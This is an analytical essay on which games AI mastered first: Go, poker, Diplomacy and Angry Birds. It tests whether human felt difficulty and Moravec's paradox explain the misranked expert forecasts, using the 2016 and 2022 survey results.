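# Which games AI mastered first, and whether human difficulty misleads forecasts

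## Four games and the question of what is hard for machines

People take years to master the board game Go and minutes to learn the phone game Angry Birds, but artificial intelligence programs reached the top level in Go first. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Seven years later, Wolter, Haase and Kirsch (2023) wrote in *AI Birds* that they knew of no Angry Birds program that came close to human play.

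Games are a convenient test of what machines can do because the rules stay fixed and anyone can compare one group's results with another's. Forecasters can also name a milestone, meaning a stated level of play in a stated game, and predict when a machine will reach it. The game falls when a machine reaches that level, and anyone can then check the forecast. Some of the rankings that forecasters made this way were wrong, and Angry Birds is the best-known example. One possible reason is that forecasters rely on felt difficulty, which is how hard a task seems to people, judged by the effort, training or talent it takes them. Whether felt difficulty is a bad guide, and how, depends a good deal on what the games require of a player.

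### The rules, and what people find hard

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the empty crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed. A player captures a stone, or a connected group of stones, by occupying every empty crossing next to it, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. Both players see everything. The hard part is judging which groups are safe and how a fight in one corner will affect the far side of the board a hundred moves later. For *Exploring the brains of Baduk (Go) experts*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2013) recruited 17 expert players in South Korea. On average, they were about 17 years old and had trained for twelve and a half years, so a typical player had started before the age of five.

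No-limit Texas hold'em is a form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards in stages (three, then one, then one). The players bet before the first stage and after each one. A player may fold, match the current bet or raise it, and "no-limit" means that a raise can be as large as the player's whole stack of chips. If everyone else folds, the last player left takes the pot; otherwise the best five-card hand wins it. People find it hard to work out an opponent's cards from their bets, and their own bets give away information too. Luck also makes it hard to learn from results, because players often win a hand after a bad decision.

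In Diplomacy, seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. A player who controls 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. Each round starts with talk, much of it private. The players then write orders for their armies and fleets in secret and reveal them all at once. A unit can hold its ground, move, or support another unit, including another player's. Two units of equal strength block each other, so players need each other's help to make much progress, but no rule makes them keep their promises. The game has no dice or cards, and the difficulty lies in persuading other players and judging whom to believe.

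In Angry Birds, a single player uses a slingshot to fire a fixed sequence of birds at pigs sheltering in and around structures of wood, ice and stone. For each shot, the player chooses how far and in what direction to pull back the sling, and can sometimes tap the screen during the flight to set off the bird's special power. Destroying every pig solves the level, with extra points for damage and for unused birds. Stephenson, Renz and colleagues (2018) remark in *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition*, a report on the yearly contest for Angry Birds programs, that even a child could learn the game within a few minutes. But the harder levels take foresight. Wolter and colleagues describe one in which the player must fire a blue bird before a yellow one. The yellow bird can smash through both wooden pillars and hit the pig. The blue bird can break only one pillar, which brings down the stones and makes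 the level unsolvable. The player therefore has to waste the blue bird, for instance by shooting it over the structure.

The usual contrast between Go and Angry Birds is a little unfair, because it compares the time needed to *master* Go with the time needed to *learn* Angry Birds. The rules of Go also take only minutes to learn, and people who know how Angry Birds works still fail levels. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) compared image-reading AI models with a human player on 34 levels, and the human solved 22 of them. Angry Birds is still easier for newcomers, who solve levels on the first day, whereas a newcomer to Go loses to nearly everyone for a long time. But a milestone that requires beating the best players depends on how good those players are, and a forecaster can learn little about that from how easy the game is to start.

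### What the games ask of a program

In a game of perfect information, such as Go, every player can see the whole state of play. Hold'em has hidden information, since each player's two cards stay private until the end of the hand. Diplomacy is in between, because everyone can see the pieces but not the orders or the conversations. Angry Birds has no opponent to hide anything, but the player still does not know how heavy a block is or how easily it slides. Stephenson and colleagues explain that a program in the contest works from the same screenshots a person would see. The organisers also supply a vision module that finds the rough outlines of the objects.

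Moves can be discrete, so that a program could list them one by one, or continuous, so that between any two moves there is always another. Go offers about 200 choices per turn against about 35 in chess, according to Jung and colleagues. No-limit hold'em offers more, because each number of chips is a separate raise. In Diplomacy each unit has few possible orders, but ten units with ten possible orders each give ten billion combinations. Of the four games, only Angry Birds has continuous moves. Renz (2015) notes in *AIBIRDS* that the release point and the moment of the tap can both vary continuously, at least in theory, and that in practice the number of different shots is huge.

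A simulator is a program that computes what follows from a move, so that a machine can try moves before making them. A Go simulator is trivial to write because it only has to apply the rules. It places the stone, removes any captured stones, and gives the exact new position. A program can do this millions of times and look as far ahead as its time allows. Angry Birds also runs on a simulator, but contest entrants can't access it. Renz, who organised the contest, says that a chess player knows the result of a move in advance, whereas the result of a shot becomes known only by simulating it, which requires the masses, friction and other properties that the program cannot see. Two of the ten entrants in 2017 built their own simulators from what they could detect on the screen. Stephenson and colleagues found that the predictions were sometimes wildly wrong, which led the programs to take poor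 shots.

Self-play is training in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. After each game it becomes more likely to choose the moves that won, then plays again against a slightly better opponent. This requires a game with an opponent and a version of it that runs fast. Go and hold'em have both. Diplomacy has both for the orders players give, but copies that negotiate only with each other could pick up habits that no human would recognise. Angry Birds, in its ordinary form, has no opponent. The closest substitute is practice on a great many levels, which was hard in the contest because its version of the game had few varied levels to train on and, as Wolter and colleagues point out, ran only at normal speed.

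### Which level of play

Beating the average player, ranking in the top 10% and beating the best player are very different achievements, but people who write about AI conflate them. DeepMind's Agent57, for example, outscored a typical player, though not necessarily the best one, at all 57 of the Atari video games it tried, according to Superinteressante's *Inteligência artificial aprende a jogar 57 jogos de Atari melhor que humanos*. For Angry Birds, the stated target has usually been the highest of the three. Renz gives the contest's goal as playing new levels as well as the best human players or better, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked machine-learning researchers when a machine would play new levels "better than the best human players".

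Whether AI mastered Go or two-player hold'em first depends on the level of play chosen as the milestone. In the spring of 2015, four leading professionals played 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Three of the four finished ahead of it, but by so little that the Carnegie Mellon team declared a statistical tie, as Augenstein (2015) reported in *Humans Beat Supercomputer at Poker*. The team was judging its own program, so its verdict may be somewhat generous. No Go program had yet beaten even one professional on equal terms. Hold'em therefore came first if the milestone is a draw with the best players, but Go came first, in 2016, if the milestone is beating them. A program beat top players at two-player hold'em in 2017, and in 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, as Alexander recalls in *Through a Glass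 Darkly*.

The order in which AI mastered Diplomacy and Angry Birds also depends on the level of human play used as the standard. Renz reports that the best Angry Birds programs of 2014 scored in the top third of the people who played against them, above the average player. No program played Diplomacy with negotiation that well until 2022, when Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of the regular players in an online league. Programs therefore passed the average player in Angry Birds eight years before they did in Diplomacy, but they reached the top 10% in Diplomacy first and had not yet done so in Angry Birds as of 2023, according to Wolter and colleagues.

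That account relies heavily on the 2014 result, which is hard to reconcile with later ones. In 2017 the organisers gave 45 people and the four best programs ten minutes on four new levels. Forty-four of the 45 people beat every program, and the top human score was 178,290 points, against 73,540 for the best program. Wolter and colleagues say that programs have not defeated average human players. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) describes a separate test built on Angry Birds, in which random play scores 0 and the average person scores 100. Several programs from the contest took it, and none scored above 14. Perhaps the levels got harder after 2014, or the volunteers got better. The organisers wrote new levels each year and recruited human players from whoever came to the conference, so "average" meant something slightly different each time. *Hi-Phy* (2021) states that no program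 had outperformed humans in any of the yearly challenges, which is compatible with the top-third placing in 2014 if "humans" means the best human players. A claim about when machines mastered a game is therefore of little use unless it specifies the level of human play they matched.

A milestone can also specify training conditions. One Go milestone in the researchers' surveys required a program to beat the best players after practising on only as many games as those players had played, about 50,000. In 2023, seven years after AlphaGo's victory, Alexander counted this milestone as still unmet.

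### Three readings of Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the claim that the abstract reasoning people find hard is easy for machines, while the perception and physical skill people find easy are hard for them. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined our senses for so long that we don't notice how much they do. People have since used the term for at least three different claims.

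On the strong, inverse reading, the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out how useful this would be if it were true, since forecasters could predict what machines will do next by asking how hard it is for humans. Applied to the four games, the inverse reading predicts that machines would master Go first and Angry Birds last. Hold'em and Diplomacy would come in between, but their order depends on which one people find harder, which is unclear. This vagueness is a weakness, so anyone testing the inverse reading has to rank the games by how hard they feel to people before looking at the dates.

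The perception reading is narrower and closer to what Moravec wrote. It holds only that perception and physical skill are harder for machines than abstract reasoning. If that is right, AI should master Go, hold'em and Diplomacy, in any order, before Angry Birds. This assumes that Angry Birds counts as a task of perception and physical skill, although the player needs no limbs and the contest's vision module does much of the visual processing. The player must still guess how things will topple, which Stephenson and colleagues describe as something humans are naturally good at from visual information alone. A defender of the perception reading would count that ability as part of our inherited physical sense, but a critic could call it mechanics, a highly abstract kind of reasoning.

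On the no-signal reading, how hard a task feels to people doesn't predict how hard it is for machines. AI as Normal Technology takes this position, arguing that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it can't predict which problems will be easy or hard for AI. This view implies no particular order among the four games, so it is hard to refute with so few cases. If every order were equally likely, Angry Birds would have had a one in four chance of coming last.

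If the inverse reading holds, a forecaster who ranks tasks by felt difficulty should reverse the ranking. If the perception reading holds, the forecaster should expect physical tasks later and leave the rest of the ranking unchanged. If there is no signal, the ranking is useless. Felt difficulty may also do little harm, either because forecasters hardly rely on it or because it serves them tolerably well. As Alexander recounts, the median forecast of 352 researchers in 2016 was that a program would win the World Series of Poker in 2019 and that one would beat the best Angry Birds players in 2020. The poker forecast was right to the year, but in 2023 programs still had not beaten the best Angry Birds players.

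## What forecasters expected and how their rankings fared

The most famous early forecast about game-playing programs was wrong by thirty years. *Computer chess* (van den Herik, 2018) reports that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus remarked that no program could play even amateur chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

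Whether human difficulty misleads forecasters is mainly a question about the order in which they expected AI to master games. If every game took twice as long as a forecaster expected, the dates would be wrong but the ranking would still be correct. Only a few rankings exist, and the earliest come from researchers who worked on games themselves.

### Rankings by game researchers

Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) reviewed the games that programs had solved and predicted how strong programs would be at 15 games in 2010. They put each game into one of five classes. The top class is for solved games, where someone has worked out the result of perfect play and a strategy that achieves it. In the other four, from strongest to weakest, programs are definitely better than the best human, equal to the best human, better than most humans, or of amateur strength. Hsu (2013) gives the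 list and these definitions in *Games solved*, a lecture on the article. The table below compares seven of the forecasts with the results that Hsu and Müller (2023) report in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*.

| Game | Strength forecast for 2010 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Awari (an African board game) | Solved | Researchers solved it in 2002 |
| Checkers | Solved | Researchers solved it in 2007 |
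| Othello | Solved | A researcher solved it in 2023 |
| Chess | Better than the best human | Deep Blue had beaten the champion in 1997 |
| Chinese chess | Equal to the best human | Programs played at a high professional grade by 2007 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Better than most humans | A program beat a woman professional in 2010 |
| Go | Amateur | Programs reached the first master grade for amateurs in 2010 |

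These forecasts were good, and none in the table was far off. Othello came thirteen years later than predicted, and Chinese chess programs were strong in 2010 but had not clearly equalled the best player. The forecasters put bridge level with shogi, but it is less clear whether bridge programs had reached that level by 2010.

Many of the predictions were easy, though, and a ranking that mostly describes the present is a weak test of forecasting. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, reported that programs already surpassed the best humans at checkers and Othello and played chess about as well as the world champion. The forecasters who predicted that chess programs would be better than any human by 2010 only had to assume that the programs would keep improving. An older list has the same weakness. Victor Allis and two colleagues made their predictions for 2000 in 1990, and the games they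 expected to be solved by then included Connect Four and Qubic, which by Hsu's account had already been solved in 1988 and 1980.

Besides how hard a game feels to players, the game researchers could consider its size. Van den Herik and colleagues compared two measures of size. State-space complexity is the number of legal positions, and decision complexity is roughly the number of lines of play a solver has to examine. They concluded that decision complexity matters more for solving a game. Hsu estimated the number of positions at about 10^12 for awari, 10^21 for checkers and 10^28 for Othello, and researchers solved the three games in that order. Most people would struggle to say which of the three feels hardest. Go has about 10^172 positions against 10^46 for chess. A forecaster would rank Go last by either counting positions or asking players, so the correct forecast for Go doesn't show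 which method works.

### Go and poker before they fell

The 2002 list puts Go programs at amateur strength in 2010 and gives no date for beating a champion. In an editorial of about 2004, van den Herik expected slow, step-by-step progress in computer games until at least 2010, "and for Go even longer". This was reasonable, since Go programs were still far from professional strength in 2002 despite much work on them. A special issue that van den Herik edited reports that by then Go had been the subject of more than a dozen doctoral theses and over 50 programs had entered tournaments.

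David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, correctly predicted that a program would first beat the world chess champion in 1997 and that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. But he did not expect a Go program of world-champion strength until about 2035. He admitted the mistake in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, which appeared a month before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. By then, AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0.

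Levy based his date on the number of possible moves in Go and on the fact that strong players, in his view, couldn't explain their judgements. They say that one side has "better shape", which programmers can't turn into code. The second reason is closer to Moravec's idea that skills we can't describe will be hard for machines than to an argument from how hard Go feels, because an expert may see good shape at a glance. It failed for Go because AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions from strong players' games and didn't need anyone to explain their judgements.

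The Go results that Hsu lists weakly hinted at an earlier date. A weaker player in Go can receive a handicap of extra stones, placed on the board before the game starts. In 2008 a program beat a professional with eight extra stones, and in March 2012 the program Zen beat one with four. A straight line through those two results reaches zero in 2016, the year AlphaGo won. But forecasters could not have reliably predicted the date from that line, because it rests on only two results against different opponents, and a program had also lost with seven extra stones in 2008.

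Very few published forecasts seem to have put no-limit poker much later than it came, though dated forecasts from before 2016 are hard to find. By then AI's prospects in the game looked good. Claudico had come close to four leading professionals in 2015, and that same year a Canadian team essentially solved two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Müller explains that, in practice, someone could play against the team's program for a lifetime without being able to show statistically that it fell short of perfect play. The only group on record as dating poker too late is the machine-learning researchers who answered a 2022 survey, whose median forecast was 2027, eight years after Pluribus.

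### What researchers said in 2016

In May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo's victory, Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the main results. The *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace worked, gives a fuller set of answers.

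The survey had 32 narrow milestones, and each respondent saw four of them, chosen at random, in one of two forms. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median forecast is the middle answer to the 50% question in the first form. Of the 352 respondents, only 37 considered poker and 39 considered Angry Birds, split between the two forms. Each median therefore rests on roughly 20 answers, which is not many when the medians differ by a single year.

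A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. A demonstration proves that a task was feasible, but a task may also have been feasible without one, since perhaps nobody with enough money tried. The researchers forecast that a leading laboratory could have a winning Angry Birds program within a year of starting in 2020. No such program appeared, but strictly speaking that doesn't refute the forecast. Because the definition allows almost a year for the work, someone who expects a task to become feasible in 2020 might reasonably expect to see it done in 2021.

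Eight of the milestones concern games. The table gives the 2016 medians from AI Impacts, the figures Grace and colleagues published, the 2022 medians and the 2023 gradings.

| Milestone | 2016 median (years) | Published figure (years) | 2022 median | Status in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3 | 3.6 | 2027 | Met in 2019 |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | 3 | 2024 | Not met |
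| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 5 | 6 | 2025 | Not met, arguably |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 5 | 6.6 | 2027 | Not met |
| Beat the best Go players with human-like training | 8.5 | 17.6 | 2032 | Not met |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 8.8 | 2027 | Not met, arguably |
| Match a novice at a random game within 10 minutes | 10 | 12.4 | 2032 | Not met |
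| Explain a program's choice of moves to a layman | 10 | 10.2 | 2031 | Met in 2022 |

This doesn't look much like a ranking by felt difficulty. Picking up an unfamiliar computer game in ten minutes and playing it as badly as other beginners is about as easy as any gaming task for people, yet the researchers expected AI to do it seven years later than winning at poker. They expected AI to take five years to reach beginner level at Atari after 20 minutes of practice, the same as for beating the world's best StarCraft players. Presumably they knew that programs of the time needed enormous amounts of practice, and the question mentioned that the original Atari program had trained for hundreds of hours. Grace's team didn't ask respondents how they arrived at their dates, so their reasoning is uncertain. But the researchers can't have believed in general that whatever is easy for a person is easy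 for a machine, even if felt difficulty misled them about Angry Birds.

By these medians, AI reached the poker milestone on time, although it may have been feasible a year earlier, given how "feasible" was defined. "Well enough to win the World Series" is a slightly odd standard, since luck affects thousands of hands in a tournament and no program has to enter one. Alexander reports that three judges nevertheless agreed that Pluribus met it.

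### Why Angry Birds comes first in the published paper

The published paper lists the two games in the opposite order, with Angry Birds at 3 years and poker at 3.6, although both orders come from the same survey.

The median of 3 years for poker is the middle answer among people who were asked the first form of the question. To get one figure that used both forms, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, showing how the chance that the milestone is feasible rises year by year. Then they averaged all the respondents' curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

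The averaging reversed the order because the second form favoured Angry Birds by more than the first favoured poker. In the first form, poker led by one year. In the second, the median respondent gave Angry Birds a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years and poker only 70%. If a milestone has the same chance of being reached each year until it is reached, these percentages imply even odds after about 3.0 years for Angry Birds and 5.8 years for poker. On this rough conversion, Angry Birds led by almost three years.

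Grace and colleagues averaged the answers because, they note, research gives no clear guidance on which form of question leads to more accurate forecasts. Whether the experts ranked poker and Angry Birds correctly therefore depends on the form of the question.

The experts answered Grace's survey after AlphaGo had already won, and the survey's Go milestone was a harder one that required human-like training, so saying they expected AI to master Angry Birds before Go is also an exaggeration. Grace's team did not ask about Diplomacy, and the 2002 list includes Go but not the other three games. No single list ranks all four, and the only two that any of these forecasters compared directly are poker and Angry Birds.

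### How well the 2016 forecasts scored

In February 2023, Levermore (2023) graded the 32 milestones and judged that ten had happened. He scored the medians with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

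The survey gave only three probabilities for each milestone, each with a date, so Levermore simplified. He allowed five and a half years for tasks to become feasible, plus one for a laboratory to carry them out, and counted each forecast as the highest probability whose date fell within the five and a half years. If none did, he used 10%. The researchers had put a 90% chance on poker by exactly 5.5 years, so that forecast counted as 90%. The poker milestone had been met, which made the error (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The forecast for explaining moves counted as 10%, and because Levermore judged that programs could do this, the error was 0.81. The Angry Birds milestone had not been met. Its 90% date was six years, so the forecast counted as 50% and the error was 0.25. If the limit had been six months longer, the forecast would have counted as 90% and the error would have been 0.81.

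Across all 32 milestones, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random, so that poker, for example, might get the dates for folding laundry, the score worsened to 0.31. When he made every forecast later or earlier by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5, the scores were between 0.24 and 0.29. He took these results as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas of AI would progress fastest.

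The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Levermore shuffled only once and got an unrepresentative result. With his grading and rounding, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A fairer test is to compare the ranking with no ranking. Levermore estimated that the researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones to have happened. A forecaster who gave every milestone the same chance, nine in 32 or 28%, would have scored 0.22. So the researchers did well at predicting *how many* milestones would be reached, but their opinions about *which* improved the score by less than 0.01. Levermore says the rounding penalizes their forecasts rather heavily, and a finer method might show more skill. His impression was that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

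Alexander, using nearly the same gradings, was much more impressed at first. He counted six milestones that the researchers had expected too early and six too late, as unbiased forecasts should show. Only Angry Birds fell outside the researchers' 90% range. But he was checking whether the dates were too early or too late overall, and a forecaster can pass that test even if the predicted order is close to random.

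### The 2022 survey and Metaculus

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. Only 45 of the 740 respondents had also answered in 2016. This time the forecasts did badly. Alexander counts nine milestones that happened earlier than the median forecast and none that happened on time or later. Eight of the nine came so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

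Alexander also compared the order in which the researchers expected AI to reach the milestones with the order in which it did. He found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The researchers had again expected Angry Birds to come first, and AI still hadn't reached that milestone.

That correlation is a weak basis for conclusions about games. Most of the 32 milestones have nothing to do with games, and most of the nine that had been reached involve language or code. Language milestones that were reached early lowered the correlation at least as much as the Angry Birds milestone, which hadn't been reached. Poker lowered it too, because the researchers gave a date of 2027 for something that had happened in 2019. Either they hadn't heard of Pluribus or they assumed that the question meant something harder, so their ranking of poker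 can't have reflected the evidence about how hard it is for machines.

Alexander suspects that many respondents don't reason about particular tasks in much detail, and instead give easy-sounding tasks about three years, medium-sounding ones five to ten and hard-sounding ones about fifty, whatever year it is. If so, the forecast dates should move later as time passes. Between the surveys, which were six years apart, the median forecast moved three years later, and the forecast for Angry Birds moved four, from 2020 to 2024. This is the best evidence in the surveys that how hard a task feels influences forecasts, because "easy-sounding" probably means easy for a person, at least in part. But it could equally mean that the task sounded close to what programs could already do, and we can't tell which from the surveys.

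Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and build a track record, did no better on Angry Birds. They gave a machine a 60% chance of winning the 2017 contest against humans, which the programs lost badly. This single miss was a modest error, with a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.36, against 0.25 for a 50% forecast. More questions on Angry Birds and on Diplomacy have since appeared on Metaculus, but they had different wordings and forecasters, so they can't be combined into a ranking. On AI in general, the site has been useful but not outstanding. Alexander cites figures by the forecaster Vasco Grilo for 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI.

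### Scoring the order of the eight game milestones

Concordance scores a forecast's ranking separately from the accuracy of its dates. It is the share of milestone pairs that arrived in the forecast order, among pairs whose actual order is known. A pair counts half if the forecasters gave both milestones the same date. A perfect ranking scores 1, a fully reversed one scores 0, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

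By Levermore's grading, AI had reached two of the eight game milestones by 2023. These were poker and explaining a program's moves, which Alexander dates to 2019 and 2022. AI reached both before any of the other six, which settles the order of 2 × 6 = 12 pairs. The order of poker and the explanation milestone is also known, which makes 13.

Poker had the earliest median forecast and was the first milestone AI reached, so all seven of its pairs are correct. The explanation milestone had a median of ten years, tied for last, but AI reached it before six others. Four of those six had earlier medians, so the forecasters got these pairs wrong. The other two also had medians of ten years, so each pair counts as half. The total is 7 + 1 = 8 correct pairs out of 13, or 0.62.

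This score is slightly better than chance, but removing just one of the eight milestones can change it greatly. Without poker, only the six pairs with the explanation milestone remain, and the score falls to 1 out of 6, or 0.17. Without the explanation milestone, it rises to 6 out of 6. There is a fair case for leaving that milestone out, since explaining moves isn't a level of play.

Two of the gradings are also open to dispute. Levermore and Alexander count the Atari milestone as unmet, although some would say that Agent57 reached it in 2020. They also count the milestone for StarCraft II as unmet. StarCraft II is a fast war game in which players gather resources, build armies and can't see most of what the enemy is doing. Müller names DeepMind's AlphaStar among the successes of deep learning in games, and in October 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the top league on the game's public ladder.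 But on a strict reading Levermore and Alexander are right, because the milestone requires a program to beat the *best* players at least half the time while playing from a video of the screen. AlphaStar hadn't shown that it could beat them that often, and it received data about the units through a special interface.

The definition of "feasible" makes the strict reading less secure. DeepMind only had to be able to meet the milestone within a year if it chose to. A laboratory that had just reached Grandmaster might well have managed the rest, though nobody can now settle whether it would have. The table shows how much the two disputed gradings matter, with StarCraft dated to late 2019, after Pluribus.

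| Grading | All eight milestones | Without poker | Without explaining moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's | 8 of 13 (0.62) | 1 of 6 (0.17) | 6 of 6 (1.00) |
| Atari met in 2020 | 8.5 of 18 (0.47) | 1.5 of 11 (0.14) | 6.5 of 11 (0.59) |
| StarCraft met in 2019 | 12.5 of 18 (0.69) | 5.5 of 11 (0.50) | 9.5 of 11 (0.86) |
| Both met | 13 of 22 (0.59) | 6 of 15 (0.40) | 10 of 15 (0.67) |

The score stays between 0.47 and 0.69 with all eight milestones, but it never rises above chance when poker is left out. On Levermore's grading, the published figures give almost the same result as the medians, again ordering 8 of 13 pairs correctly. They do better than the medians if Atari counts as met, with 11 of 18 pairs correct (0.61). The published figures wrongly put Angry Birds ahead of poker, but they order some other pairs better because averaging moved Go with human-like training and the random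 game later in the ranking.

The poker forecast deserves some weight, because the researchers correctly ranked poker first among the eight milestones. A random ordering would do that one time in eight, though, so luck would produce the same result fairly often. Poker was also the milestone on the list that programs had visibly almost reached in 2016. The forecast shows that researchers can recognise a game that AI is about to master, but not that they can rank the rest.

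Levermore and Alexander graded the list in 2023, and no complete regrading seems to have followed. Some of the six open milestones may well have been met by late 2026, perhaps without anyone testing a program on the survey's exact terms. Unless someone revises the old gradings, later results can't change the 13 pairs, because any milestone met after 2023 comes after poker. Later results can only settle the 15 pairs among the six open milestones, which would bring the total to 28. If all 15 pairs except the ties matched the researchers' forecasts, the final concordance would be 22 of 28, or 0.79, and if they all went the other way, it would be 9 of 28, or 0.32.

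Angry Birds will affect the 2016 ranking's score more than any other open milestone, because the researchers expected it before the other five. If it is the last of the eight to fall, the ranking can order at most 17 of the 28 pairs correctly, or 0.61. If Atari also counts as met in 2020, the maximum drops to 14 of 28, the score expected by chance.

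## The view that what people find hard is easy for machines

Moravec's argument gives a reason to expect AI to have trouble with any game about how objects fly and fall. If the researchers who answered the 2016 survey had taken it seriously, they would probably have predicted a later date for Angry Birds. Moravec published the argument 28 years before the survey, so he could not have devised it to explain the failed forecast. However, it fits the four games less well than its popularity suggests.

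### How Moravec explained the pattern

Moravec's argument in *The Universal Robot* (1991) started from a disappointment in robotics. By 1965, he recalls, programs could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to cameras and robot arms. The reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year university students, but the best robots needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. The gap remained in 1991. Carnegie Mellon University had built two computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but a person had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

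Moravec had already explained the gap in *Mind Children*. Our ancestors had to see and move to survive, and over hundreds of millions of years evolution organised large parts of the brain for these jobs. Those parts work without our noticing, so catching a ball feels easy, and it impresses nobody because nearly everybody can do it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it, and people have to do it slowly and deliberately. AI as Normal Technology quotes Moravec's remark that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it".

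On this account, how hard a task feels reflects how well evolution prepared people for it rather than how much computation it takes. A program that sees has to match an ability that evolved over a very long time, while a chess program only has to beat a brain that is rather bad at chess.

The weakest step in Moravec's argument is from an ability's age to its difficulty, because an old ability can be simple. Animals have followed moving spots for a very long time, yet Moravec reports in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that a computer running a million instructions per second can track a white spot on a mottled background. *AI as Normal Technology* calls the evolutionary explanation highly dubious and criticizes AI researchers for making claims about brains without any training in neuroscience or evolutionary biology. Moravec's credentials don't settle whether he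 was right, but his argument needs an estimate of how much computing the old abilities take, which he tried to get from the eye.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, is a convenient place to start because robot vision programs do some of the same work. It sends its output through the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, each reporting edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec reckoned that the retina processes about ten images per second and that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

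1,000,000 fibres × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. If the rest of the brain does as much work per cubic centimetre as the retina does, a computer needs 100,000 × 1,000 MIPS, or 100 million MIPS, to match all of it.

Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions per second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was worth roughly 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took Kasparov's close match with Deep Blue as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one third might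 have sounded plausible too if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much computing power.

The estimate is very rough. In 1991 Moravec used the same retina to arrive at a tenth of the later figure. The researcher Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that the retina is unusually optimised tissue and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too low, although his neuron counts imply that it is too high by that much. His separate calculation, based on the connections between groups of cells in the cortex, gave 10 billion MIPS. Moravec answered that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can build two small neurons or one large one with the same resources. Depending on the method, the estimate ranges from 1 million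 to 10 billion MIPS.

The economist Robin Hanson asked why computing power should be the main obstacle. Progress had followed hardware in fields such as chess and speech recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need so much computing. They preferred problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which faster hardware doesn't supply. Moravec replied that most of our intuitive intelligence is unconscious and requires both enormous computing power and a huge store of knowledge, but he still thought that computing power determined the pace of progress.

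Angry Birds fits Hanson's objection better than Moravec's estimate. An ordinary phone computes the flight of the birds and the collapse of the towers, so the physics can't need much computing power. The contest programs lacked knowledge, since they could not see how heavy or slippery the blocks were.

Computer vision is a better case for Moravec, even though AI as Normal Technology presents it as a counterexample. People used to cite vision as a hard problem for machines, but around 2012 programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects, thanks to deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on examples. Most of the ideas dated from the 1980s, but AI as Normal Technology explains that progress had to wait until researchers started using graphics chips. This supports Moravec, who had blamed a shortage of computing power. The breakthrough refutes the view that perception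 would stay hard for machines, but Moravec never held that view.

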